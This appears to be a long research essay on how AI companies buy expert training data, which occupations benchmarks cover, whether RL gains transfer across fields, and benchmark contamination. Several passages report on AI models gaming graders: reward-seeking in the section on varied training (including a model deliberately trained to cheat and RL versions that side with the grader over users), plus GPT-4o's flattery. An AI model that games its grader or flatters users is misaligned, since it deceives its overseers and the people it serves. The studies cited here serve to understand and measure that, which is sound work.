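Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, applied Holmstrom and Milgrom's model directly to AI benchmarks. In their version, a designer decides how much each test item counts towards the published score, and an AI company then decides where to invest. In the simplest case, the best weight for an item is

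*xw* / (*x* + *rs*)

where *w* is the item's value to society, *x* is how easily investment improves it, *s* is how much the result varies by chance and *r* is how much the company dislikes risk. If *rs* is four times *x*, the best weight is one fifth of the item's true value, the same as the credit for conservation in the illustration. A low weight can therefore be sensible for work that is valuable but very noisy to measure, because a cautious company may not invest if its progress might fail to show up in the score.

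Haupt and colleagues also compared a widely used collection of tests with the preferences of 1,500 workers, who had said which parts of their jobs they wanted AI to take over and where they wanted to stay involved. Few test items matched work that the workers wanted improved, and the mathematics sets did worst. For every mathematics item, another item matched both kinds of preference at least as well and one of them better. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is narrow because it leaves out students, scientists and consumers. It also counts only direct usefulness at work, and AI companies may have bought mathematics data mainly because it was a convenient way to teach a model to reason.

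### Which jobs have tests?

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* estimates how much American work existing AI benchmarks cover. Mercor used a US Department of Labor database that divides the economy into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. The 22 tasks for lawyers, for example, range from drafting contracts to supervising assistants. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks that leading models have not yet mastered and that require a model to carry out realistic work instead of answering questions. A language model matched each benchmark prompt to the tasks it resembled, and human experts checked some of the matches. Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it.

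By this standard the tests cover 924 tasks, or about 5 per cent, and 208 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 per cent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Coverage varies widely between job families, and six of the 22 have no covered occupation.

| Job family | Occupations with a covered task | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
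| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administration | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

The map shows where tests exist, which can differ greatly from what AI companies buy. Healthcare has the lowest share in the table, yet at least 15 platforms were advertising for medical and nursing experts in late 2026. Mercor's rule against question-and-answer tests would also exclude HealthBench, the public medical test, so a company could spend heavily on medical advice without changing the map.

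Mercor sells expert work, so it also gains from showing gaps, and it says it hopes the map will "help fill" them. It acknowledges that some of its choices lower the coverage figures. Any incomplete list of benchmarks misses some work, and leaving out tests that models have mastered may hide the jobs they do best. The differences between job families are probably more reliable than the headline 90 per cent figure, although Mercor limited the number of benchmarks per family, which understates software's lead.

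*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026), an earlier academic study whose method Mercor built on, found an even stronger tilt towards software. It collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and matched a large sample of the tasks to occupations. Most of the examples belonged to computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6 per cent of American workers. Managers do 88 per cent of their tasks digitally but account for only 1.4 per cent of the examples, and legal work is 70 per cent digital but accounts for 0.3 per cent. The study also found that the benchmarks concentrate on gathering information and using computers, and barely test dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job.

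The two studies explain the pattern differently. Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmark designers choose tasks more for convenience than for economic value, preferring work with clear instructions and easily checked results. Mercor found that tests were more likely to cover a task if its occupation had a larger wage bill, and concluded that the AI community was starting with the biggest labour markets. For example, the tests cover many of the tasks lawyers do but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks.

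Mercor's selection may have produced some of this relationship, because Mercor gave priority to economically valuable work, limited the number of software tests and included its own benchmarks, one of which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Still, the two explanations can both be partly right. Easy grading would explain why software has so many more tests than anything else, and wages would explain which professions come next. Together they could explain why legal work has tests for five of its seven occupations but makes up only 0.3 per cent of all examples.

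### Chefs, screenwriters and quality that no test measures

Vendors also recruit in fields that are neither easy to grade nor obviously lucrative. The listings that beSpacific mentions are for chefs, wildlife-conservation scientists, archivists, private investigators and rental-counter clerks. Longreads introduces an essay by Fowler, a screenwriter who was hired for and dismissed from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Patel and AJ expected in 2025 that AI companies would eventually use RL in hundreds of specialised fields. The range of people vendors look for suggests that companies don't buy only data that is valuable and quantifiable.

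But a listing shows that somebody placed an order, not how large the order was. Even in the illustration above, the neglected field gets 4 per cent of the budget. If AI companies spend $5 billion on human data in 2026, the low end of the likely range, 4 per cent is $200 million. That would buy about 120,000 tasks at $1,650 each, the cost worked out earlier for a carefully written legal task. Vendors could therefore employ many chefs and archivists while most of the money went to code and office work. A person's profession also doesn't always show what the AI company is buying, since a screenwriter may spend a project grading business emails.

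Revenue gives companies a better reason to buy hard-to-measure quality, because customers can notice quality that no benchmark measures. Asked why Anthropic's Claude had been better at coding and writing than its competitors for so long, Chen said that data was a big part of the answer. He also stressed the choices behind the data, such as whether a company cares how a website looks or only whether its code works. His other example was an eight-line poem about the moon. A buyer could use a checklist to confirm that the poem has eight lines and mentions the moon, but a buyer with more taste would pay people to look for imagery and surprise.

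Chen sells that kind of judgement, and he gave no experiment that separates the effect of data from everything else Anthropic did. His account is plausible for programming, where customers can try two models on the same job and switch to the better one. It also suggests that work without a public benchmark may still be measured. Surge has physicists, teachers and programmers try models on their own work and check the answers in detail. If private evaluations like these raised the credit for conservation from one fifth to one half, conservation's share of the budget in the illustration would rise from 4 to 20 per cent.

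Customers may still reward things that aren't good for them. Patel and AJ attribute the excessive flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o partly to training on users' preferences. Chen described spending half an hour perfecting an email with Claude before realising that the email didn't matter. A company that measured his satisfaction, or the time he spent, would have counted the session as a success.

### Fields that stay unbought

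Fields where results are slow to appear are among those that attract little spending on data, whether benchmarks or customers guide the purchases. Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which is quick to propose but takes years to test. A reading curriculum or a plan to restore a wetland has the same problem. Benchmarks can't score results that don't exist yet, and customers have to pay before they know whether the advice worked.

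An AI company can pay conservation scientists to judge a plan on paper, and vendors do recruit them. Their judgements don't provide evidence about what conserves wildlife, and a model trained on them learns to write plans that today's experts approve of. If it proposes something that would save more birds but that the experts think is wrong, it gets a lower score.

Some private records are hard to recreate. A former banker can reconstruct a typical deal from memory, but a child-protection worker who invents case files will mostly include the kinds of case she remembers and leave out the ones nobody understood at the time. Expected revenue does little to help if the law or professional ethics forbids the sale of the real files. The organisation that holds the records may be able to train a model on them itself. Patel and AJ describe an OpenAI service that lets a business train a model with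 its own grader. This may give one hospital or agency a better model without improving the models everyone else uses.

Small markets are an easier problem to overcome, because the data might well pay for itself. In an occupation at the bottom of Mercor's chart, where workers earn $500 million a year between them, an AI company that could earn 1 per cent of that sum would take in $5 million a year. A thousand tasks at $1,650 each would cost $1.65 million. But the researchers who specified and checked those tasks could have worked on an occupation with a $50 billion wage bill, where 1 per cent is $500 million. A shortage of such researchers could lead companies to put off buying data on the work of court clerks and veterinary nurses, even if it were cheap. If AI models take over more of the specifying and checking, small occupations should benefit sooner than fields with slow results or private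 records.

Other work has large benefits but no obvious customer. Krier and Wang, in *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs*, give two examples: judging the risk of escalation in an international crisis and making energy supplies more resilient. They argue that companies may underinvest in such problems because they "do not promise easy returns", and that governments should commission benchmarks for them. A respected public benchmark could increase the credit an AI company gets for progress, provided the company cared about its ranking. Benchmarks would work better for energy, where engineers can simulate a power failure and check whether the supply holds, than for crises, where nobody can rerun events to find out which advice would have prevented a war.

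## Does buying data in a field produce ability there, and does the ability spread?

People who say that data purchases shape AI may mean that data bought in a field raises ability in that field, or they may mean something much stronger, that ability appears only in fields where somebody has bought data. An AI company that orders a thousand accounting tasks to make its model better at accounting is relying only on the weaker claim. If the stronger claim is true, the same model will stay poor at veterinary medicine until somebody orders veterinary tasks.

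The company could test whether the accounting tasks work by training two copies of one model with the same amount of computing, giving the tasks to only one of them, and comparing the two on accounting problems that neither had seen. The bolder claim, that models improve only in fields where someone has bought data, is easier to refute in principle, since one field where they improved without any purchases would be enough. But orders are secret, so an outsider who sees a model improve at veterinary medicine can't tell whether somebody paid a few hundred vets to produce training data.

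### Why the timing of purchases proves little

Spending on expert data and models' abilities both rose steeply between 2024 and 2026, but almost everything else that goes into a model changed too. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate that pretraining fell from 67 per cent of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing use at the start of 2024 to 7 per cent at the end of 2026, while post-training rose from 5 to 55 per cent.

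Individual models show the same change. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, used about 140,000 processor-hours for RL, a twentieth as many as for pretraining. Beam, which the American company Reflection AI released in October 2026, used about 7.1 million hours for RL on newer chips, more than for pretraining. If Beam gives better accounting advice than R1, the cause could be accounting data, fifty times as many hours of RL across all tasks, or a better base model.

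Comparing fields helps a little in isolating the effect of buying data. Suppose models' scores in law rise from 30 to 50 in a year when companies buy legal data, while scores in veterinary medicine, where nobody buys data, rise from 30 to 44. Subtracting the 14 points that both fields gained suggests that the legal data added 6 points. But suppose practice in reading contracts also raised veterinary scores by 4 points. Then the legal data added 10 points to law, and the comparison understated its effect because the ability spread. The comparison could also overstate the effect, because companies tend to buy tasks that their models already pass occasionally, so law may have been about to improve anyway.

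### Training on professional tasks

Some vendors have trained a model on their own product and measured the result. In Mercor's experiment, training on 1,800 professional tasks raised the corporate-law score of the open model GLM 4.7 by about 22 points. Surge ran a similar test in office work, using an imitation customer-support department with 23 software tools and rubrics written by experts (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*). After one pass through the training tasks, the model's pass rate on tasks it had not seen rose from 25.37 to 36.76 per cent.

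The model also improved on three outside benchmarks, by 7.4 per cent on retail customer service, 6.8 per cent on a broad test of using software tools and 4.5 per cent on making several software calls at once. These gains are roughly 40 to 65 per cent of the 11-point gain on Surge's own tasks, which is a lot for benchmarks that the training didn't cover. But retail service is very close to customer support, and all three benchmarks involve operating software. The results suggest that a model can apply what it learns on one help desk to another, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would get better at contracts. Because they compare the model only with its version before the training, they also can't show whether a similar amount of any other practice with software would have produced the same gains.

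Both experiments used expert tasks, but developers can also train a model for professional work without buying tasks from a vendor. *WorkGenesis* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model, GLM-5.2, to generate occupational tasks. It reports that training on these tasks raised a model's pass rate from 13.4 to 25.2 per cent on a version of APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of banking, consulting and legal work. For comparison, Vidgen and colleagues found in January 2026 that the best general models passed between 22.7 and 27.3 per cent of the original tasks, depending on the profession.

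This is good evidence that practice in a field raises scores there and that the practice doesn't have to come from a vendor. But experts still played a part, because professionals wrote the test that showed the improvement. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, is also one of the Chinese developers to which SemiAnalysis believes Surge has sold environments. If so, some of the knowledge in the generated tasks may have come from experts paid by Surge and reached the new model indirectly.

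According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA built a finance training environment to target the abilities that an existing benchmark, the Vals.ai Finance Agent, measures. The model searches American company filings, extracts evidence and submits an answer with its sources. NVIDIA deliberately used the same tools in training as in evaluation to avoid mismatches, so a higher score could come partly from knowing the search tool well. A test with unfamiliar tools would show how much finance the model had learned.

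Training on a field's data can also fail to produce ability in that field. In the Scale AI experiment, a small model trained on medical rubrics met more of the criteria, but the judges found its answers worse overall.

### Training in one field and testing in another

One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics practice carries over less well to other abilities. Several experiments from 2025 can help check that claim. They used models that are weak by current standards, so the direction of their results is more informative than the size.

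*Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared models before and after RL, grouping them by the field they were trained in. In a more controlled experiment, *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on different kinds of computer-generated puzzle and tested each copy on kinds it had not trained on. Each test used three separate training runs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Reported change in accuracy | Source |
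|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | +2.18% | *Breaking Barriers* |
| Mathematics | Code | +4.77% | *Breaking Barriers* |
| Code | Code | +9.49% | *Breaking Barriers* |
| Code | Mathematics | +15.44% | *Breaking Barriers* |
| Mathematics, code or both | Tasks that need a lot of knowledge | −0.27% | *Breaking Barriers* |
| Logic puzzles | Graph puzzles | +9.1% | *REASONING GYM* |
| Logic puzzles | Cognition puzzles | +13.3% | *REASONING GYM* |
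| Games | Algebra | +21.8% | *REASONING GYM* |

The results support the founder's remark fairly well. Code practice helped with mathematics much more than mathematics practice helped with code. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training improved puzzle-solving but often made models worse at code. Oddly, the code-trained models in the table improved more at mathematics than at code. The gap between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because each row may reflect different base models and training recipes, and a model that is already good at code has less room to improve there.

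What a model has learned before RL seems to affect how widely the benefits spread. *Can One Domain Help Others?* also trained two versions of a model on code. The version that had already learned to follow instructions then improved on most tests in other fields, but not on a number puzzle called CountDown, while the base version showed a different pattern. So the same coding tasks might help one company's model in many fields and another's in only a few.

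The row with a negative number shows the clearest failure to transfer. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.08 per cent in mathematics and 5.82 per cent in code, but nothing on tasks that need a lot of knowledge. Training on knowledge-heavy reasoning, however, did improve mathematics and code. If legal work resembles knowledge-heavy tasks, a company can't expect training on code to improve its model's legal work, though training on legal work might make the model slightly better at coding. One likely reason mathematics and code don't transfer is that practice at reasoning doesn't supply missing facts, such as when a tenant loses the right to end a lease.

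*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) offers an explanation based on pretraining. It trained each model in one of six fields and tested it in all six. Mathematics, code and science improved a good deal whichever field the model was trained in. Logic, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly when the model was trained in that same field. The paper notes that these three are less common in pretraining text. On this view, training in almost any field can bring out abilities that pretraining covered well, but a field it covered thinly needs its own data.

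That can't be the whole explanation, because practice in mathematics and code didn't help with subjects that need a lot of knowledge, even though plenty has been written about them. But if it is partly right, expert data should make the most difference in areas with the least public writing, such as a bank's internal paperwork, and less in fields that textbooks and online forums cover well.

The largest gain in the table deserves some suspicion. The model that practised games improved by 21.8 per cent in algebra but remained poor at games. *REASONING GYM* suggests that it learned to work within constraints, which also helps in algebra. It may have learned something simpler, such as giving its final answer in the format the grader accepts. A general habit like that would count as transfer in every experiment described here but would be worth very little to a customer.

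### Does the data teach a skill or draw one out?

Two older projects made it seem that post-training adds very little. In 2023 researchers at Meta and several universities trained the model LIMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen example answers. It became a capable assistant, and they concluded that almost all its knowledge came from pretraining. In early 2025 another team made s1 by training an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems with reasoning traces, and the model got much better at competition mathematics. A thousand problems can't contain much mathematics, so the training must mostly have drawn out what the model already knew.

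RL has a similar limit, and Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe it with an equation from evolutionary biology. The Price equation gives the change in the average level of a trait from one generation to the next. For a trait that can be read directly from a model's answers, such as whether an answer about a lease checks the notice clause, the equation is

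change in the trait = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Here *s* is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and *ω* is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much *s* and *ω* vary together.

Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers check the notice clause. One step of training makes each of these answers 1.2 times as likely and each of the others 0.95 times as likely. The share that checks the clause rises to 0.20 × 1.2, or 24 per cent. The covariance is 0.24 − 0.20, or 0.04, which equals the rise of 4 percentage points. If no answer had checked the clause, the covariance would have been zero and training could not have raised the share.

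Training can change a trait even if the grader doesn't reward it directly. If answers that check the notice clause also tend to be longer, training will make answers longer as well. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They tested it by training a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a grader that rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a hint from a user that was correct between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the training run. They then measured how far wrong hints swayed the model on 512 separate questions, and the equation closely tracked how this changed during training. A buyer of legal tasks may therefore change how a model behaves in ways they didn't ask for.

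The technical report on Beam adds a rule for predicting which behaviours will grow. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the push that a behaviour receives from each batch of RL is proportional to

*π* × *Ā*

where *π* is the share of attempts that show the behaviour and *Ā* is how much better than average those attempts score. Suppose an excellent habit appears in 1 per cent of attempts with an advantage of 1, and a mediocre habit appears in 50 per cent with an advantage of 0.1. The excellent habit gets a push of 0.01 and the mediocre one 0.05. The mediocre habit grows faster at first because the model shows it so much more often.

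Experts' work is therefore important even if RL only draws out existing abilities. If a lawyer's example answers raise the excellent habit from 1 to 20 per cent of attempts before RL begins, its push rises to 0.20, four times that of the mediocre one. Beam's developers studied behaviours relevant to safety, not professional skills, so applying the rule to lawyers is an extrapolation. They found that a behaviour's frequency before RL helped to predict its frequency afterwards, but also that RL could change that frequency dramatically.

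Finance training also depends on what a model can already do. *Mint-Agent* (2026) describes a specialist finance model that first learns from the reasoning traces of two stronger models. Its developers then drop any task the model solves in more than eight trials out of ten, and postpone tasks on which every attempt gets the same score.

RL may still produce something new. A language model gives some probability to almost any answer, and each round of training changes which answers are common enough to build on. A model might learn to find the notice clause, then to check the rent account, and later to combine the two in a way it almost never did at the start. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, studied this in an artificial system of rewriting rules, where they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. They concluded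 that RL can build higher-level strategies out of simpler skills.

That is harder to establish for a commercial model. Developers now add reasoning traces before post-training officially begins, and Lambert says it is unclear whether a true base model, with little ability to reason step by step, still exists even inside AI companies. Researchers who start an experiment from one of today's "base" models may therefore credit pretraining with skills that came from data someone had already bought.

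The distinction matters to the buyer mainly because it affects how much data to order. If the model already has the skill, a thousand good examples may be enough, and ten thousand would be a waste. If the model lacks the facts, or almost never takes the right approach, the buyer needs data that supplies what is missing.

### Assembled field by field, or general?

In late 2025, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI models improve field by field. He asked why AI companies would pay for practice with particular web browsers and spreadsheets if their models were close to learning as people do. A new accountant who knows one bookkeeping program can usually learn another at work, without first failing a few hundred times on a simulated copy.

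AI companies' behaviour fits this view. They train separate specialists and then combine them, and NVIDIA built a finance environment when it wanted better results in finance. The results of the experiments with logic, simulation and tables fit it too. The view could also explain why models seem so broadly able. If companies buy practice in every field that customers care about, customers will rarely ask for work that models haven't practised.

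The opposing view is that companies are buying variety, and the particular fields matter less than they seem to. On this view, a model that has practised in enough environments learns habits that help in almost any field, such as breaking a job into parts, noticing that a search has failed and checking a result before submitting it. Lambert puts the current scale at around a million environments. Barber and Denain quote Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that models trained this way "spontaneously develop strategies" that look like reasoning to people.

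In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, training on a simple mixture of all six fields did as well as or better than training on a single field. This is the best experimental evidence that ability spreads, because if each field needed its own training, a model that divided its training among six should have done worse than models trained on only one. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that draw on common skills, which suggests that buyers hope for some spread.

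Heavy spending on particular fields is consistent with this view. Suppose a model would score 80 per cent on a set of accounting tasks after general training alone, and 85 per cent with accounting data added. A company would pay a few million dollars for the extra five points if they won it customers, even though most of the model's ability came from general training.

Scores tend to rise together across benchmarks. WorkGenesis, for example, improved results on three tests of professional work. People often cite this pattern as evidence of a general ability, but it would also appear if companies bought data in every tested field every year. In January 2026, the best scores on APEX-Agents were 27.3 per cent in banking, 25.9 in corporate law and 22.7 in consulting. These scores could be close because one underlying skill limited all three, or because Mercor had designed the three sets of tasks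 in the same way and AI companies were buying similar amounts of practice for each. With only 160 tasks per profession, differences of a few points could also be chance.

Tracking fields where nobody has a reason to buy data would be more informative. If models kept improving at tasks such as cataloguing parish records or diagnosing diseases of ornamental fish, that would count against the bolder claim about purchases. But few benchmarks cover such work, because benchmark makers and data buyers prefer many of the same fields.

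### What AI mathematics adds

In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 statement about how sharply waves can focus, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. No vendor could have sold OpenAI the proof, because no one had found one. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The model proved the conjecture in every dimension, using a newly constructed differential equation. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, whose three-dimensional case mathematicians had proved only in 2025. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a version checked by the proof-checking program Lean the next day.

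This is very strong evidence that a model can go well beyond what experts have shown it. No expert knew the answer, so none could have written it as an example or listed its crucial step in a rubric.

The proof is much weaker evidence that ability spreads between fields. AI companies bought mathematics tasks early, and models can practise on them at an enormous scale. If progress happens field by field, the most spectacular results should appear in a field like mathematics. The proof is also compatible with the founder's remark to Barber and Denain, which was about how much practising mathematics helps with other things, not with mathematics itself.

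OpenAI announced two other results on the same day. Its models disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a long-held assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain logical problems, and produced an existence proof for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. The three results span analysis, the theory of computation and mathematical physics, and few specialists work in all three. But each result is a proof, so one well-practised skill could have produced them all. Such a model may still give poor advice about an office lease if it has had no exposure to the local rules.

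The results suggest that ability spreads easily between kinds of work that have the same form, such as proofs in different branches of mathematics or help desks in different businesses, and less easily to work that depends on separate knowledge. Field therefore seems to be the wrong unit for predicting where ability will spread. If that is right, a buyer who wants broad ability should buy data for different forms of work, and doesn't need data for every job title.

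### Why varied training favours general strategies

A simple calculation shows why varied training environments might produce general habits. Suppose a company can afford 1,000 rounds of practice. Each environment has a trick that works only there and receives 5 points of reinforcement per round. A general habit, such as rereading the instructions, works everywhere but receives only 1 point per round. If all the rounds take place in one environment, the trick's total is 5,000 points and the general habit's is 1,000. If the company divides the rounds evenly among 100 environments, each trick is practiced for 10 rounds and its total is 50 points, while the general habit's total is still 1,000.

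The numbers are illustrative and assume that the habit carries over fully from one environment to the next. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops the idea formally. It breaks down the change in how often a trait appears into the training pressures that cause it, and predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

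One such strategy is to work out what the grader rewards and do that. It can earn rewards in legal, coding or customer-support tasks, whether or not the AI understands the work. An earlier article, *Physics of RL*, explores this with a simplified mathematical model. On each attempt, the AI either reasons about its reward or simply does the task. It has a separate level of skill at each approach, which improves with use, and practice in one environment can help in similar ones.

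In a single environment, reward-seeking becomes dominant if it starts out more effective than the ordinary approach and the ordinary approach doesn't catch up quickly, or if the two start out level but reward-seeking improves much faster. As the number of environments grows, reward-seeking benefits more from practice elsewhere, so enough variety can make it dominant even when it is very rare at the start. In the simulations, the variety needed rises as the starting frequency falls, in a nearly straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

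The conclusion depends on the assumptions that thinking about the reward helps on average and that this skill carries over at least as well as ordinary skills do. *Physics of RL* acknowledges other simplifications, including the assumption that getting better at the task itself does not improve the reward-seeking approach. A reader replied that arithmetic also generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. That seems right, and it matters for data buyers because varied training data favours whatever works across many tasks, which could be careful checking, arithmetic, pleasing the grader or a mixture of them.

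Experiments on reward-seeking have given mixed results. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of RL and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. To check that the method could detect reward-seeking, they also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to cheat on tasks. Its average shift in the grader's favour was 86 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the unmodified model.

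*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after RL, and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, or the effect may depend on something particular to OpenAI's training. Neither experiment varied only the number of environments, so neither directly tests the prediction about variety.

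If the prediction is right, it complicates the evidence for general ability. A model trained on purchased tasks in fifty fields could score higher in a fifty-first because it has become more capable in general, or because it has become better at predicting what graders reward. Only the first kind of improvement would be useful on a job that nobody grades.

### An experiment that could settle it

An AI company could settle the question by choosing at random which fields to buy data in. It could take twelve fields, some with plenty of public text and some with very little, and randomly pick six. It would buy 1,000 tasks in each of the six, train one copy of a model on them, and test that copy in all twelve. If it repeated this with new random picks, it would buy data in each field in some rounds but not others, so differences between the fields would average out.

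Every run would need the same base model, total compute, number of attempts per task and starting pass rate. The company would also need comparison models.

| Model | Extra training | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| A | Expert tasks in six random fields | The effect of buying data, in those fields and in the other six |
| B | The same computing, spent on mathematics and code | Whether any well-graded practice would have done as well |
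| C | Model-made tasks in the same six fields | Whether the practice has to come from experts |
| D | As many expert tasks as A, all in one field | Whether variety helps ability to spread |

Suppose model A beats model B by 12 points in the fields where the company bought tasks and by 1 point in the others. That would support the view that progress happens field by field. If the gains were 12 and 10 points instead, most of the benefit would have spread to the other fields. If model C did as well as model A, the improvement would depend on practice rather than on buying the tasks.

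The tests would need as much care as the training. A supplier that did not provide the training data should write them, using software and rubrics unfamiliar to the model, and professionals should judge some of the work without knowing which model produced it. In some tests, what the grader seems to want should conflict with what the customer needs, to catch a model that has only learned to please graders. Testing each model with one attempt per task and with 64, before and after training, would help to show whether the model gained a new skill from the data or became more reliable at one it already had.

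At $1,650 for a carefully written task, buying 1,000 tasks in each of the twelve fields would cost about $20 million, or about 2 per cent of what Handshake estimates a leading AI company spends on human data in a year. The company could reuse the tasks in each lottery. The computing and the researchers' time would cost more, and the experiment would have to run at two or more model sizes, because results from small models may not hold for large ones.

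Companies that already train specialist models and combine them could run a cheaper version of this test. They could leave out the legal specialist, train the final model as usual and see how much worse it does at legal work. Repeating this for each specialist would show which purchases the final model didn't need. The test would still miss the effect of whatever the specialists inherited from the model they all started from, including any expert data used to train it.

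## What do benchmark scores mean when training data resembles the test?

AI companies often buy training data with a benchmark in mind, and the public then judges their models by the scores. If the data closely resembles the benchmark, a high score may be weak evidence of how well a model does other work. The data can range from copied test questions to general material on the subject, and a score means something different in each case.

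### From copied questions to general study

The simplest problem is contamination, which occurs when training data contains a benchmark's own questions or answers. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3. Its RL data contained exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers have since fixed the mistake.

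Close variants are harder to find. One problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming problems, is to write a function that turns nested lists into a single list. Olmo 3's data contains a function that does the same job with different code, and a model that learns to write one can write the other. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one such variant for every MBPP problem and for 76 per cent of the problems in a test set from CodeForces programming contests. These are minimum figures, since the researchers searched only 1 per cent of the pretraining text.

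A model can also practise the same kind of task without seeing any of the benchmark's problems, which researchers call training on the test task. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to repair a bug in a real program so that the program's tests pass, and vendors sell tasks in the same format with other bugs. Barber and Denain mention that Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for environments, has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks. One of their interviewees thought the best makers of training tasks were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used", so some resemblance is hard to avoid.

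A model might instead get broad training in programming, from manuals and from writing many kinds of software, without ever attempting a repair in the benchmark's format. Most people who see a high score probably assume that it came from this kind of training.

Developers usually check for contamination by searching for matching text. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched for identical runs of 50 characters. A variant with new names and different wording passes such a filter. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' filters on the variants they had found, and no single method removed more than 6.5 per cent. Together, the methods removed about 11 per cent of the CodeForces variants and 0.6 per cent of the MBPP ones.

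A more careful search should catch more overlap. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, about five million pairs, looking for shared text, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. But even a perfect search of this kind would keep a training task that asks a model to do a different job at a computer's command line, where the Terminal-Bench tests also take place. The developers would want to keep it, because command-line work is the skill they are trying to teach.

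Practice on the same kind of task as the test can teach useful skills. A law student who works through old bar exams learns some law as well as how to sit the exam, and a model that has repaired thousands of bugs is probably more useful to programmers. But unequal practice makes scores harder to compare. If one student has done fifty old exams and another has done none, their scores are a poor guide to which of them knows more law.

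### The founding study

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) named this practice and measured its effect in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They divided 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Around that time, developers began to report practices such as adding instructions and example answers to pretraining text. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems.

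Newer models also tend to use more computing, so the researchers fitted an equation that separates the two effects:

accuracy = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

Here *C* is the compute used in pretraining, *c* is the level of compute at which scores start to rise above guessing, *α* is how fast they rise after that, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same pretraining compute.

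To correct for differences in preparation, the researchers gave every model the same practice and then tested it again. For MMLU, they fine-tuned the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, on about 600,000 mathematics problems. They also gave practice to only some older models to see whether this would create a similar lead.

| Comparison | Test | Lead before equal preparation | Lead after |
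|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| Newer models over older ones | GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over older models without | MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 |
| Older models with practice over older models without | GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 |

The newer models' lead almost disappeared, and practice alone gave older models a lead of about the same size over older models without it. The choice of test also affected which family of models looked best. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 seemed clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 and the open Pythia models, but after equal preparation none of the three was ahead relative to the computing used to train it.

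Test questions copied into the training data probably don't explain newer models' lead over older ones on MMLU. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer and older models were about level when the evaluator measured the probability each model assigned to each possible answer. When the evaluator listed the same answers as options to choose from, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. If they had memorised the questions, they should have led in both formats.

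MMLU normally lists the answer options with each question. When the researchers left out the list and measured the probability each model assigned to each answer, the newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. People used MMLU as a test of knowledge, but it also measured skill at multiple-choice questions, and the newer models had improved mainly at that skill.

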